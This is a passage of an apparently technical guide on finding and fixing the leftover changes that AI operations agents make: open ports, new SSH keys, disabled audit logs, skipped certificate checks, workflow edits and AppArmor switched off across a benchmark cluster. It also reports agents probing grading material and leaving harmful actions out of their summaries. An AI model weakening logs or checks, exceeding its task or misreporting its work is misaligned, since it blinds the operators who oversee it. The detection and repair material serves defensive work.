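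These findings don't give a rate for keys left by operations agents. Attackers try to stay hidden, and they reuse the same key on thousands of machines, which made the search possible. If an agent generated a new key for each job, its keys would be much harder to find this way unless the company had kept copies of the public keys. The scan also couldn't show how long the keys had been there. It does show that a working key can stay on a server without causing any fault that would make the owner look for it.

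### The agent's own tokens

An agent also has credentials that people gave it before it started, such as tokens for a code repository, a chat service or a cloud account. The agent didn't create these, so they aren't leftover changes, but they can remain valid after it stops. Temporary credentials, such as those AWS issues, expire automatically, while a fixed API key usually works until someone revokes it at the service that issued it.

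Developers often store such keys in the configuration files that connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in these files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them still worked. It partly blames popular setup guides, which recommend putting the key directly in the file. Anyone who copies a working key can use it without the agent.

*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes an October 2026 report on unused agents by Arrakis Security, which sells security products for AI agents. Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run for 60 days, and 44% hadn't run for 180 days, but they still had their credentials and connections. Of all the agents examined, 19% used keys and tokens that never expired and were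 embedded in their configuration.

The 60-day figure probably overstates how many agents are neglected. An agent that prepares a quarterly report would count as dormant for about a month of every quarter, though it is working as intended. The 180-day figure avoids that problem and better estimates how many agents people have abandoned. The sample consists of Arrakis's own customers, who may have more agents than most companies or worry about them more. It also covers agents for all kinds of business tasks, and the dormant share could be quite different among operations agents.

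About a quarter of these dormant agents could still be started from outside the company through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts a program when it receives a request, without checking who sent it. In a company with 1,000 enabled agents that matched these averages, 760 would have been idle for 60 days, and an outsider could start about 190 of them. The outsider wouldn't need to steal a token, because the agent would use its own. The harm, if any, would depend on what instructions the agent accepts and what its credentials allow.

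Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says that when people stop using an agent, nobody removes anything because nobody is responsible for it. That seems likely, and the same problem would arise when someone stops an agent deliberately. An operator who stops a misbehaving agent but leaves its webhook and tokens in place has ended only the current run. With Microsoft's controls, the operator can disable the agent's cloud identity, which keeps it from signing in to that cloud. But if the agent also has a fixed key for an outside service such as GitHub, that key works until someone revokes it there.

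## Disabled logging and disabled security checks

At 14:16 the invented agent turned off the server's audit logging because the disk was nearly full. The missing log keeps the company from finding out whether anyone got in, but unlike the open port or the new SSH key, it doesn't let anyone in. Disabling a security check, such as an automatic scan of new code, doesn't let anyone in either, but it lets later mistakes through, including ones unrelated to the agent.

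### What logs record

A company with servers in a cloud can keep four main kinds of log.

| Kind of log | What it records | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Management events | Changes to the account's resources and settings | Someone attached a new policy to the backup job's role |
| Data access | Reads and writes of stored data | The backup job read a customer's file |
| Host activity | Events inside one machine, such as logins and commands | Someone logged in as root over SSH |
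| Network flows | Which addresses exchanged traffic, on which ports, and how much | An outside address received 2 GB from port 22 |

Cloud providers generally record management events by default, but customers often have to turn on other kinds of logging. AWS warns that logging data access can cost extra. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, data access logs are off by default for every service except BigQuery, a data analysis service, because they can grow very large. Some of these logs may therefore be off before an agent does anything.

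### Ordinary reasons to turn off a log

A full disk is an obvious reason for an agent to disable logging. Turning off a log stops it from growing but doesn't free any space, so an agent trying to fix the problem quickly would probably delete old entries too.

Logging can also cause the fault an agent is asked to fix. An administrator can set Linux's audit service to shut the machine down when the disk fills up, so that nothing happens unrecorded. An agent asked why a server keeps shutting down may correctly trace the fault to the audit log, and turning the log off will stop the shutdowns. An agent may also turn off a log that repeats one warning thousands of times, because the repetition can make it hard to find the error it is looking for. And an agent that has to cut a cloud bill can easily save money by turning off detailed logs, because the website runs just as well without them.

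A narrower fix usually exists, such as moving old entries to cheaper storage or filtering out the one repeated message. But it takes more steps, and the service recovers either way.

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents disable logging or security checks, though Anthropic blocks this by default. The behaviors Jha and colleagues identified don't include disabling logs, but their tasks gave agents little reason to try it.

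An agent can also leave logging on but shorten retention, the period for which the system keeps old entries. In CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, a shorter period permanently deletes everything older, according to AWS's *How do I restore or prevent deletion of logs or log groups*. AWS's *put-retention-policy* says the deletion typically takes up to 72 hours, so an operator who notices quickly may still save some entries. Azure waits 30 days before removing the data so that customers can reverse a mistake, according to Microsoft's *Manage data retention in a Log Analytics workspace*. If an agent cut retention from a year to seven days and the operator noticed a week later, the older logs would probably be gone on AWS but still recoverable on Azure.

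Keeping logs for less time may not save money. Azure lets customers cut the time logs stay immediately searchable to four days, but Microsoft includes 31 days in the price of collecting the data, so going below that saves nothing.

### The gap that nobody can fill

Suppose the operator discovers all five of the hypothetical agent's changes at 09:00 the next morning and reverses them. Closing port 22 blocks new connections, and turning logging back on records new events, but it can't recover the overnight events, which were never logged.

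The port was open for 18 hours and 51 minutes. The server's log covers only the first 7 minutes of that, provided the agent didn't change or delete the old entries. The operator now wants to know whether anyone used the other four weaknesses.

| Weakness | Log that would show its use | What the operator has |
|---|---|---|
| Broad storage policy | Data access log | Nothing, unless the company had turned it on |
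| Open port | Network flow log, server's log | Flow log only if the company had turned it on; server's log ends at 14:16 |
| SSH key | Server's log | Log ends at 14:16 |
| Password in the repository | Database's log of connections | Nothing, unless the database keeps one |

A flow log could show that an outside address exchanged a lot of traffic with port 22 at 03:00, but not what the person connecting did on the server.

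Without such a log, the operator can either assume that nobody got in or treat the server as compromised, which may mean rebuilding it and replacing every secret on it. The second choice is safer, but it can take about as much work as recovering from a real intrusion, even if nobody got in that night.

A complete log on the server wouldn't have settled the question either, because an intruder with root access can edit it. Many companies therefore send each entry to a separate machine as soon as the server writes it. That protects existing entries from an intruder, but when an agent turns off logging on the server, the separate machine stops receiving entries too.

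### Records that the provider keeps

An account administrator can't turn off every log. CloudTrail's immutable event history is on by default in every AWS account and free to view, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*. It holds the past 90 days of management events. It doesn't record data access, so it would show who deleted a bucket but not who read the files in it.

For a longer or fuller record, a customer creates a trail, which delivers events to a storage bucket and can include data access. AWS's *Turning off logging for a trail* describes how an administrator can stop a trail with one button and a confirmation. An agent with an administrator's credentials can also stop it. Entries already in the bucket stay there, and some delayed events from before the stop may still arrive. Some customers use an event data store, a searchable collection of the same kinds of events.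 AWS's *StopEventDataStoreIngestion* describes a command that stops new events from reaching it.

None of this affects the event history, so for the first 90 days after a trail is stopped, the company can still look up every management event since then. But if an agent stops a trail on March 1 and nobody notices until September 1, 184 days have passed and the event history covers only the last 90. The management events from the first 94 days are gone, along with any data access events the trail would have recorded over the whole period. An administrator who finds the backup job's broad policy in September could no longer look up who attached it in March.

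Searching the event history is also slow because each search covers only one account and one Region (a geographic group of data centers). A search can filter by time range and only one other attribute, such as a user's name.

Microsoft and Google keep similar records.

| Provider | Record that customers can't turn off | Records that an administrator can stop |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Management events, for 90 days | Trails and event data stores |
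| Azure | Activity log of changes to resources, for 90 days | Copies kept for longer |
| Google Cloud | Administrators' changes and automatic system changes | Data access logs, and storage of refused requests |

Azure's log entries can't be changed or deleted, according to Microsoft's *Monitor security events by using Azure Monitor*. Google Cloud logs administrators' changes even if a customer disables the logging service.

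Google Cloud doesn't generate audit logs for resources that are open to everyone, which it says protects the identities of the people using them. If an agent gets past an "access denied" error by making a storage bucket public, Google Cloud stops logging who reads the bucket, even though the agent hasn't changed any logging setting. The change that made the bucket public would still be logged.

Stopping a trail leaves a record too, so an investigator can see when the gap began. The reason is harder to establish, because an agent trying to cut costs would send AWS the same command as an attacker. Elastic's *AWS CloudTrail Log Suspended* (2020), a detection rule from a company that sells search and security software, describes stopping a trail as a classic way for attackers to avoid detection, but cautions that administrators also do it legitimately.

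### Checks that stay off

A security check examines something, such as a new version of a program, a connection or an action, before letting it through. When a check fails, an agent can fix the cause or skip the check. If the agent saves the skip in a script or configuration file instead of skipping the check once, everything that comes later also gets through unchecked.

The difference can be a few words. Both of these commands get Git past a server whose certificate has expired:

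```
git -c http.sslVerify=false pull
git config --global http.sslVerify false
```

The first turns off the certificate check for one download. The second stores the setting for that account, so every later Git command run under the account skips the check unless another setting overrides it. If the code server's owner renews the certificate the next day, downloads work normally and nobody has a reason to look at the setting. A year later, someone who can intercept the traffic could pose as the code server and supply altered code, which Git would accept.

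It is unclear how often agents save this setting. The cases Jha and colleagues recorded involve single downloads, and some were only proposals. The behavior became more common with each newer model they compared, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, though the comparison included few runs.

In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent reran a failed deployment with an option that skipped verification. The option applied only to that release. If the agent had written it into the deployment script, every later release would also have skipped verification, including releases by engineers who didn't know the option was there.

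Muted alerts are also easy to forget. An agent that restarts a database several times during a repair may mute the alarm that each restart sets off. If the operator stops the agent before it unmutes the alarm, no one will be alerted to the database's next real failure.

Removing a scan can have the most measurable effect. Suppose a scanner had refused the invented agent's 14:20 commit because it contained a password, and the agent had deleted the scanning step to get the commit through. GitGuardian's figures imply an average of about 1.5 secrets per 100 commits on public GitHub. At that rate, a team making 200 commits a month would add about three unscanned secrets a month. A review of the agent's own changes would find the password and the deleted step, but it would miss the secrets that other people committed after the agent had stopped.

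A missed scan is easier to make up for than a missing log entry. Once someone restores the scanner, it can examine everything added to the repository while it was off. But nobody can repeat a certificate check on a connection that has ended, though it may be possible to compare a downloaded file with a trusted copy.

### When an agent edits the checks on its own work

Many teams keep the instructions for their checks in the same repository as the code. On GitHub these are workflow files, which list the tests and scans to run on each pull request (a proposed change that others can review before merging). An agent working in the repository can often edit these files like any others.

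Anthropic's automatic classifier probably wouldn't stop an agent from disabling logging or security checks in a project's files. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier. The rationale is that people can review these edits through version control, which is reasonable if somebody does.

Agents' changes to deployment files are often merged without review. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, most of them by agents. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and deployment files, such as workflows or cloud configuration. Of these mixed changes, 43.1% in one of the study's two datasets and 56.2% in the other had no review by another person, and were typically merged within about half an hour. Human developers'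 mixed changes got a review 73.4% of the time.

Among contributors with no formal role in the project, 82.7% of people's pull requests got a review, compared with 63.6% of agents', so project owners approving their own agents' work doesn't fully explain the gap.

Without a reviewer, only the automatic checks remain. Soualhi and Suleiman point out that these checks become circular when a pull request alters the workflow that tests it. A green "passed" mark then gives no independent assurance, because the code may be fine or the failing test may have been removed.

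These figures don't show how often this happens, because they count every kind of deployment file and don't separate out the changes that weakened a check. The projects were popular open-source ones, whereas a company may require approval for any workflow change. Some reviews may also have happened in private messages, which leave no trace on GitHub.

Agents change pipeline files fairly rarely. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) examined 8,031 agent pull requests that touched YAML configuration files. Files for testing and release pipelines made up 3.25% of the agents' changes. Builds succeeded about equally often with such changes (75.59%) and without them (74.87%), so Ghaleb concludes that the agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. That conclusion is too strong for security checks, because deleting a failing scan also makes a build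 succeed.

### AppArmor on seven machines

The best-documented case of agents switching off a protection comes from InfraBench, the benchmark of infrastructure agents. The protection was AppArmor, a Linux system that limits what programs may do, even those running as root. Each confined program has a profile that lists the files and powers it may use, and Linux blocks anything else. If an attacker takes over a web server through a flaw, the server's profile can still keep them away from the rest of the machine.

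In one task, agents had to set up Ceph, a storage system that spreads data across several machines, on a seven-machine cluster. One AppArmor profile interfered with the setup. An agent could edit or disable that profile and leave the others in force, and Gao and colleagues report that other attempts solved the problem more narrowly. But two configurations, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Cursor's command-line agent with Composer 2.5, disabled AppArmor broadly across the cluster. As an illustration, if each machine had 40 profiles, the broad fix would remove 280 protections and the narrow one at most seven.

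Opus 4.8 was the only model to average a perfect score on this task, so it must have received full marks even for the attempt in which it applied the broad fix of disabling AppArmor. Composer 2.5 averaged 0.42 out of 1. A separate audit of the agents' commands found the two cases.

That audit flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands. Twenty-two were attempts to inspect or use the benchmark's grading material, three destroyed files, and two disabled AppArmor. The AppArmor commands were about 0.01% of the total, which understates how common the behavior was because most commands had nothing to do with AppArmor. The 18 configurations had 54 scheduled attempts at the Ceph task in total, and two in 54 is 3.7%. Two cases are too few to generalize much from either figure to other agents.

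The true number could also be higher. Logs survived for only 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, including just 3 of 36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model judged a preselected set of commands, and the researchers kept only its positive findings. Gao and colleagues therefore warn that an unflagged command may be unsafe or may never have been reviewed. The judge could also have flagged safe commands by mistake, although the paper describes both AppArmor cases specifically.

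The benchmark rebuilds its machines for every attempt, so nothing carried over. On a company's cluster, AppArmor could stay off after the agent had finished. If an engineer installed a web server months later that comes with its own AppArmor profile, the installation would succeed and the website would load, but the profile would have no effect.

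## How leftover changes are found

None of the five changes in the invented example causes a fault, so the operator has to look for them. Research has concentrated on prevention. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defenses for agents act before the model processes anything and few monitor what happens afterwards.

As Shen explains, a tool can identify a wrong setting only by comparing it with a separate description of what the administrators wanted. The seven methods below differ mainly in what they compare settings with, such as an earlier copy of the system, the company's configuration files, general rules, or a record of what the agent did.

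### Comparing with a snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of a system's settings at one moment. If the operator takes one just before the agent starts and another after the halt, a program can list every setting that differs. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents on business software, similarly compares the data before and after each task, and fails the agent if it added, deleted or changed anything the task didn't call for. Comparing snapshots works however the agent made the change and whether or not the agent mentioned it.

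A benchmark runs each agent alone in a sandbox. In a company's cloud account, colleagues and automatic updates also change settings between 14:00 and 14:22, so comparing the settings at those two times doesn't show who changed what.

The snapshot also has to cover both the server and the cloud account. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state that agents change, notes that this state is both local and remote. A copy of the server's disk would reveal the SSH key and the disabled logging but miss the storage policy and the firewall rule, which are in the cloud account.

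Copying a cloud account's settings is harder than copying a disk. According to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025), a cloud has no central record of its current state. A program must query each resource separately, and can query only resources already known to exist. Some commercial tools scan everything frequently to keep a full inventory, which is expensive and can exceed the provider's request limits. A smaller snapshot is more practical. For the backup job, it could hold the roles' policies, the firewall rules, the `authorized_keys` files, the logging settings and the identifier of the latest commit.

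### Drift detection

If a company uses infrastructure as code, its tools can report each resource whose settings differ from those declared in the code. The team can then restore the declared settings or accept the change by updating the code.

According to HashiCorp's *Continuous validation*, the company's hosted version of Terraform misses changes to attributes that the files don't manage. It also misses resources that someone created entirely outside Terraform, such as a new IAM user, so it would miss a new account that an agent made for itself that way.

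Whether drift detection finds the agent's storage policy depends on how the engineers wrote their files. If the agent edits a policy that the files declare, the edit shows up as drift. If it attaches an additional policy to the role, Terraform will usually miss it unless the files limit the role to the policies they list. Similarly, an extra firewall rule shows up if the files give a complete list of the group's rules, but not if they declare each rule as a separate item.

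The check may also come too late. According to HashiCorp's *Health*, Terraform's hosted service runs it about every 24 hours, so a port that an agent opens at 14:09 could go unreported until the following afternoon. An administrator can start a check by hand. The scheduled check can stop running without anyone noticing. Kosli, a software compliance company, warns customers not to take a green dashboard as proof that nothing has drifted, and recommends an alert if the check hasn't run.

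The report will often include changes made by people. Yang and colleagues learned from interviews with a major cloud provider that engineers bypass Terraform during incidents, performance tuning and debugging, and don't always update the files afterwards. The researchers built NSync, which uses a language model to update the files automatically. In 372 test scenarios, it produced a correct update within three attempts 97% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary Claude agent. On a single attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%.

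However, NSync treats every change as one the company wants to keep, and Yang and colleagues leave the problem of separating wanted from unwanted changes to future work. If a company ran such a tool after the backup repair, the tool could write the open port into the declared configuration. Later drift checks would then not flag the port.

### Scanning settings against rules

A configuration scanner compares the current settings with general rules, such as Tenable's rule against opening administration ports to the whole internet. It needs no snapshot or configuration files, so it works even on an undocumented system. However, it flags weak settings whether or not anyone intended them, so a port the agent left open produces the same warning as one an administrator opened on purpose.

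IAM Access Analyzer, a more sophisticated scanner from AWS, translates policies into logical statements and works out who could get access, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*. If a policy on a bucket lets in an outside account, the analyzer reports it even if that account has never used the access. The finding can take up to 30 minutes to appear after someone changes the policy.

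The external check wouldn't flag the invented agent's storage policy, because the backup job's role belongs to the company. AWS also offers an analyzer for internal access, which could report that the role can now reach a bucket of customer records. But the company must choose beforehand which resources to monitor, and it might not have chosen that bucket. A simpler scanner with a rule against wildcards would flag the policy, along with any similar ones the company already had.

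### Reading the audit log

A cloud audit log records the time of each change and the identity that made it. It covers changes made through Terraform, the web console or the command line, because all three send requests to the same cloud APIs.

The log also includes changes that someone later reversed, so a reader has to work out what remains. NSync's rules for this would also suit an operator with a spreadsheet:

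- If the log shows that someone created a resource and nobody deleted it, the resource remains, however many edits came in between.
- If someone deleted a resource, earlier edits to it no longer matter.
- Attaching and detaching the same thing cancel out in pairs, so a policy that the agent attached, detached and attached again is still attached.

Yang and colleagues warn that log entries can arrive out of order, so the last entry isn't always the most recent event.

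The quickest way to narrow the log is to search for the agent's identity, but this works only if the agent has its own. The agent in the invented example used an administrator's credentials. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent does this, every later log shows its actions as the person's. The operator can still search for the administrator's name between 14:00 and 14:22, but the results will include anything the administrator personally changed then. AWS logs IAM changes in its Virginia Region and firewall changes in the server's own Region, so the operator has to search both if the server is outside Virginia.

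*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes other ways to lose track of who is responsible. Several people may share one service account, an agent may serve many users without recording whose task it is working on, or nobody may have linked the agent's identity to an owner. The paper recommends giving each agent a lasting identifier tied to a named person who oversees the agent. AWS also advises customers to give agents dedicated identities and to prevent them from taking on roles meant for people.

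An agent often acts for someone, and a good log entry would name both. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a credential with separate identifiers for the person who delegated the task and the agent that performed it. AWS has a simpler marker, a label it automatically adds to requests an agent makes through one of the tool servers that AWS manages. A company's policies can check for that label, but an agent with a shell could run AWS's ordinary command-line tool instead, and those requests presumably wouldn't have it.

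Many companies seem to have trouble telling human activity from non-human activity. Aembit reports from a survey with the Cloud Security Alliance that 68% of organizations can't clearly distinguish the two. Aembit has an interest in that number because it sells access management for software and AI agents, and non-human activity includes ordinary scripts as well as agents.

Even if the agent had a separate identity, the cloud log wouldn't show the SSH key. The server's log includes the key only if the agent left the old entries in place, and that log has no entries after 14:16.

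### Secret scanning

A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like credentials. Some credentials are easy to recognize because they have a fixed format. For example, a private key file normally starts with a standard header. Ordinary passwords have no fixed format, so scanners look for nearby clues, such as a variable called `password`, or for strings that seem random. These methods raise false alarms and miss some passwords.

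The invented agent's script contains a complete database address with a username and password, which a scanner can catch fairly easily. The scanner might have missed the same password if the agent had put it in a comment without a label.

The scanner should read every commit, the build logs and the saved transcripts, not just the current files. It won't flag the new line in `authorized_keys`, because that line contains a public key, which isn't a secret.

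### Unused access

Unused access analysis looks for unused permissions by comparing what each identity is allowed to do with what it has done. An identity that needs two permissions and has a hundred, for example, will leave most of them unused. The method would suit the storage policy if it were faster.

AWS Security Hub's unused access findings look back over 90 days, and customers can't change that period, according to *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*. If an agent attaches a broad policy on June 1, the first finding would come around August 30. By then, CloudTrail's event history would be about to drop the record of who attached it.

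AWS's usage data covers management actions but not individual reads and writes of stored data. It could show that the backup job never deletes buckets, but not that the job never reads customer records. AWS also closes a finding about an unused permission when someone starts using it, even if that person is an intruder.

This makes the method more useful for a regular clean-up than for the hours after a halt. It can find old permissions whether an agent or a person granted them, including those granted long before anyone kept snapshots.

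### The transcript

The transcript is the agent program's record of every command it ran and the output it received. The agent's final summary is a poor substitute, because agents often leave harmful actions out of their reports.

The grading program in *Task Success Is Not Enough* ignores the agent's account of its own work. It discards tool calls that only read data, failed, or had no effect, then replays the rest in order on a copy of the starting data. This works well for a benchmark with a fixed set of tools.

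Changes made through a shell are harder to trace. If the transcript shows that the agent ran `./repair.sh`, the operator has to find the script and read it to learn what changed. Any other agents it started have their own transcripts. The last command may also have finished after the halt, so its result could be missing from the transcript.

A program should pull out the commands that change something, because an agent's transcript can be too long to read in full. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they left a log of more than 17,000 actions, according to GitGuardian. At five seconds per action, reading it would take almost 24 hours. The transcript of a backup repair is much shorter, but it should still be filtered this way.

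The agent program should also send a copy of the transcript to another machine during the run. An agent with root privileges could edit or delete a transcript stored on its own machine, perhaps just to free up disk space.

### The five changes and the seven methods

The table shows each method applied to the backup example, assuming a complete transcript and a snapshot that covers the cloud account, the server and the repository.

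| Method | Storage policy | Open port | SSH key | Logging off | Password in script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a new commit to read |
| Drift detection | If the files list all the role's policies | If the files list all the group's rules | No | No | No |
| Rule scan | Yes | Yes | No | If it also checks the server | No |
| Audit log | Yes, under the administrator's name | Yes, under the administrator's name | If the server's entries survive | If the server's entries survive | No |
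| Secret scan | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unused access | Partly, after 90 days | No | No | No | No |
| Transcript | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Either the transcript or the snapshot comparison is enough on its own to find all five changes. The transcript is easier to get because many agent programs save it by default, while someone has to remember to take a snapshot before the agent starts.

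It would still be wise to use both the transcript and a snapshot comparison, because they fail for different reasons. The transcript may not record everything a script did, but the comparison will show the result if it covers the right place. The comparison can't separate the agent's changes from a colleague's, which the transcript usually can.

Without either one, a rule scan that includes the server would still find the policy, the port and the disabled logging, and a secret scan would find the password. The server's old log entries could reveal the SSH key, but if the agent deleted them, someone would have to read every `authorized_keys` file and ask about each key they didn't recognize.

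### When a checking tool gives wrong output

A company could use another agent to search for leftover changes. But the tool that agent uses to check settings can fail by returning nothing, which looks the same as finding no problems. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle this kind of failure.

RIVA detects drift by dividing the work between two agents. One decides which property of the system to check and interprets the results. The other writes and runs the checks. RIVA must check a property with a set number of different tools, normally two, before reaching a conclusion about it. For instance, if a tool for fetching logs returns nothing, the second check could read the log files directly.

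The researchers used AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents detect, locate and explain faults in a cloud application. They compared RIVA with a single agent, both using the open model gpt-oss-120b. In some runs, they made either the logs tool or the metrics tool return empty text without an error message. The table gives the share of tasks each system solved.

| System | All tools correct | Logs tool empty | Metrics tool empty |
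|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one tool per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two tools per property | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three tools per property | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On average across the two broken tools, the single agent solved 27.3% of tasks and RIVA with two tools solved 50.0%. RIVA failed completely when it was required to use three tools, because the benchmark didn't offer three different ways to check the same thing and RIVA kept trying until it ran out of steps.

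Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the gain seen with correct tools to dividing the work between two agents. But the one-tool version divided the work the same way and did no better than the single agent, so the second check probably matters more.

The averages also don't show how broken tools affect different tasks. When the logs tool returned nothing, the single agent's success at locating faults fell from 22.2% to 11.1%, but its success at detecting them rose from 50.0% to 62.5%. The researchers explain that the agent skipped the cluttered logs and went directly to the clearer metrics. RIVA did better with a broken tool than with working ones, which suggests that some of the differences are noise.

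These results are only indirect evidence about leftover changes, because the benchmark's faults disturb a running application, which an open port does not do. Newer models would also probably score higher. Checking security settings twice is still sensible. For example, an operator can check whether port 22 is open by reading the firewall rules and also trying to connect from outside the company's network. If the rules show the port as closed but the connection succeeds, one of the checks is wrong.

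### Sorting the findings

A scan of a real company can produce far more findings than anyone can investigate in an afternoon. *JAF* (Garg, Cheezum and colleagues, 2026) uses scanner results for 315 assets, such as servers and containers. Each had between 1 and 54 misconfigurations, so the total was between 368 and 16,957. The paper reports that in real cloud environments, the share of scanner findings that an attacker could exploit or that would affect operations is often well below 0.1%. At 0.1%, even the largest possible total would include only about 17 such findings.

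Many of the other findings are intentional. A storage system may need broad access to a server's disks, for example, though the same access would be suspicious on a machine that people only use for logging in. Some findings come from what Garg and colleagues describe as "an administrative shortcut taken during incident response that was never fully reverted". People leave these changes behind much as the agent does, and the scanner lists both kinds together.

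The researchers, who work at the security company Averlon, built a system called Judge Agent Forest to help with the sorting. A language model analyzes which misconfigurations an asset's software needs, and a second copy of the model reviews that analysis alongside those of eight other assets. An evaluator accepted the resulting analyses more often when assets were reviewed together than when each was reviewed alone. However, the evaluator was the same model and also compared each asset with others, so the test may favor the new system. The paper's evidence that sorting is necessary is stronger than its evidence that this system does it well.

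After a halt, the operator has an advantage over Garg and colleagues because the agent's changes all date from a known period. If the operator scans before the agent starts and again afterwards, it can ignore findings that appear in both lists. If the second scan lists the same 1,000 findings as the first plus three new ones, only those three need attention right away. This works only if the scanner identifies each finding separately. If it reports only that a role is too broad, it might not show a new finding when the agent broadens a role that was already too broad.

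The operator should also look at findings on the same machine together, because the open port makes the new SSH key more dangerous.

### The first hour after a halt

Nobody seems to have tested a procedure for this hour, so the times below are estimates for the backup example, where the agent is stopped at 14:22. An operator who finds something dangerous partway through should write it down and close it immediately, before finishing the list.

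1. 14:22: Confirm that the agent has really stopped, along with any agents it started and any commands it had already sent. Write down when the run began and ended.
2. 14:27: Check that logging is on, and turn it back on if it isn't. Copy the transcript and the server's remaining log entries to a place that the agent's credentials can't reach.
3. 14:35: List every command in the transcript that changed something, and read any scripts the agent ran. Leave out commands that failed without changing anything, but keep the last command even if its result is missing.
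4. 14:45: Search the cloud audit log from 14:00 onwards for the identity that the agent used, in every Region it could reach. If a change isn't in the transcript, ask the person whose credentials the agent borrowed whether they made it.
5. 14:55: Check the current settings directly, or compare them with the snapshot if there is one. Include the role's policies, the firewall rules, scheduled jobs, and the `authorized_keys` file of every account on the server.
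6. 15:05: Start a drift check and a rule scan by hand, and confirm that both actually ran. Run a secret scan on the new commits, the build logs and the transcript. By now, AWS's findings about external access should include anything the agent did before the halt.
7. 15:15: Put the weaknesses that an outsider could use at the top of the list. For each one, note when it began, how someone confirmed it and who will fix it. Save the relevant audit log entries with the list.

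## How leftover changes are fixed

By 15:15 the operator in the backup example has a list of five weaknesses. Restoring every setting to its 14:00 value would leave the leaked password working, could leave an outsider logged in, and would probably make the backup fail again.

### Four kinds of repair

Restoring a setting means returning it to an approved state, for example by deleting a firewall rule or turning a log back on. Revoking access means taking away something a person or program already holds, such as an authorized key, a login session or temporary credentials. Rotating a secret means replacing it so that every copy of the old one is useless. Investigating the exposure window means finding out whether anyone used the weakness before the repair.

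Most of the example changes need more than one of these.

| Change | Setting to restore | Access to revoke | Secret to rotate | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage policy | Replace it with the narrow policy | Credentials someone may have copied, and any outside account added to a bucket | Passwords in files that someone read | Reads, deletions and changes to buckets |
| Open port | Allow only the office addresses | Connections from anywhere else | None | Outside connections since 14:09 |
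| SSH key | None | The key, and sessions opened with it | Secrets on the server, if an outsider got in | Logins since 14:11 |
| Logging off | Turn it on and free some disk space | None | None | Other records of the hours without a log |
| Password in script | Read it from the environment variable again | Open database sessions | The database password | Database logins since 14:20 |

Some of the obstacles the agent was trying to get past are still there. The backup job needs a policy that lets it write to storage, so deleting the agent's policy without replacing it would bring back the "access denied" error from 14:05. The disk is also still nearly full. If the operator turns logging back on without moving old entries elsewhere, the log may fill the disk, and whoever fixes that may turn logging off again.

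### An order for the repairs

Nobody seems to have tested which order of fixes works best. The order below is based on what each weakness allows and how quickly an operator can close it.

1. Preserve evidence. The operator has already copied the transcript and the old log entries, but should also write down who is logged in and which connections are open. That information disappears when the sessions end.
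2. Restore logging. The server then records the remaining repairs, along with any attempt to get back in.
3. Close outside access. Limiting port 22 to the office takes one command and keeps new visitors out during the slower work.
4. Remove the SSH key and end unexplained sessions. This has to come before rotation, because an intruder with root's powers could read the new password as soon as a program on the server received it.
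5. Rotate the password. It works from any machine that can reach the database, so closing a port on the backup server may not protect it.
6. Narrow the storage policy. This takes longest to do safely, and an attacker has to act as the role before the policy is any use. In the meantime the operator can attach an explicit denial of the worst actions, such as deleting buckets.
7. Test that the backup runs and that the weaknesses are gone. The operator can try to reach port 22 from outside the office, and try the old password on the database.
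8. Search for use. The search should cover the whole exposure window, including the minutes just before each repair took effect.

If someone is still deleting files, the operator should cut the connection first, even though some evidence will be lost. If the investigation finds that an outsider had root access, rebuilding the server is safer than repairing it, because the outsider could have added keys or altered programs that the list doesn't cover.

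AWS offers ready-made repair procedures, called runbooks, for some of this work. Yang and colleagues list several, including one that turns on access logs for load balancers (which spread traffic across multiple servers) and verifies the result. Another deletes the default routes from a network's route table, which removes unrestricted access to and from the internet.

Deleting those routes would make the agent's open port unreachable from the internet, but it could also take a public website offline. The firewall rule would still exist, so restoring the route to bring the website back would expose the port again. Deleting the one bad rule is a better repair, even though the runbook is more convenient.

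### Sessions and credentials that survive a repair

An SSH server checks the `authorized_keys` file only at login. If an outsider logged in at 14:50 and the operator deletes the key at 15:30, the outsider still has a working session. Restarting the SSH service usually leaves open sessions running. The operator has to list the sessions and end the ones that nobody can account for. Programs that the outsider started in the background may keep running after the session ends, so the operator needs to look for them separately.

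Closing the port may not end existing connections either. Many firewalls keep track of established connections and let them continue after someone deletes the rule that admitted them. AWS's security groups do this for some connections and cut others off immediately, depending partly on how wide the rules were. The operator can check which connections are still open instead of assuming either outcome. A database may check the password only at login, as the SSH server does, so changing the password doesn't necessarily disconnect anyone.

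Temporary cloud credentials can also outlast a repair. They last one hour by default, and a customer can extend this to 12 hours, according to AWS. Suppose someone copied a new set of 12-hour credentials at 15:00, which would work until 03:00. If the operator narrows the storage policy at 16:00, the thief immediately loses most of the access they gave, because AWS checks the role's current policies on every request. But the narrower policy still lets the role write to the backup folder, so the thief could overwrite backups for the next 11 hours.

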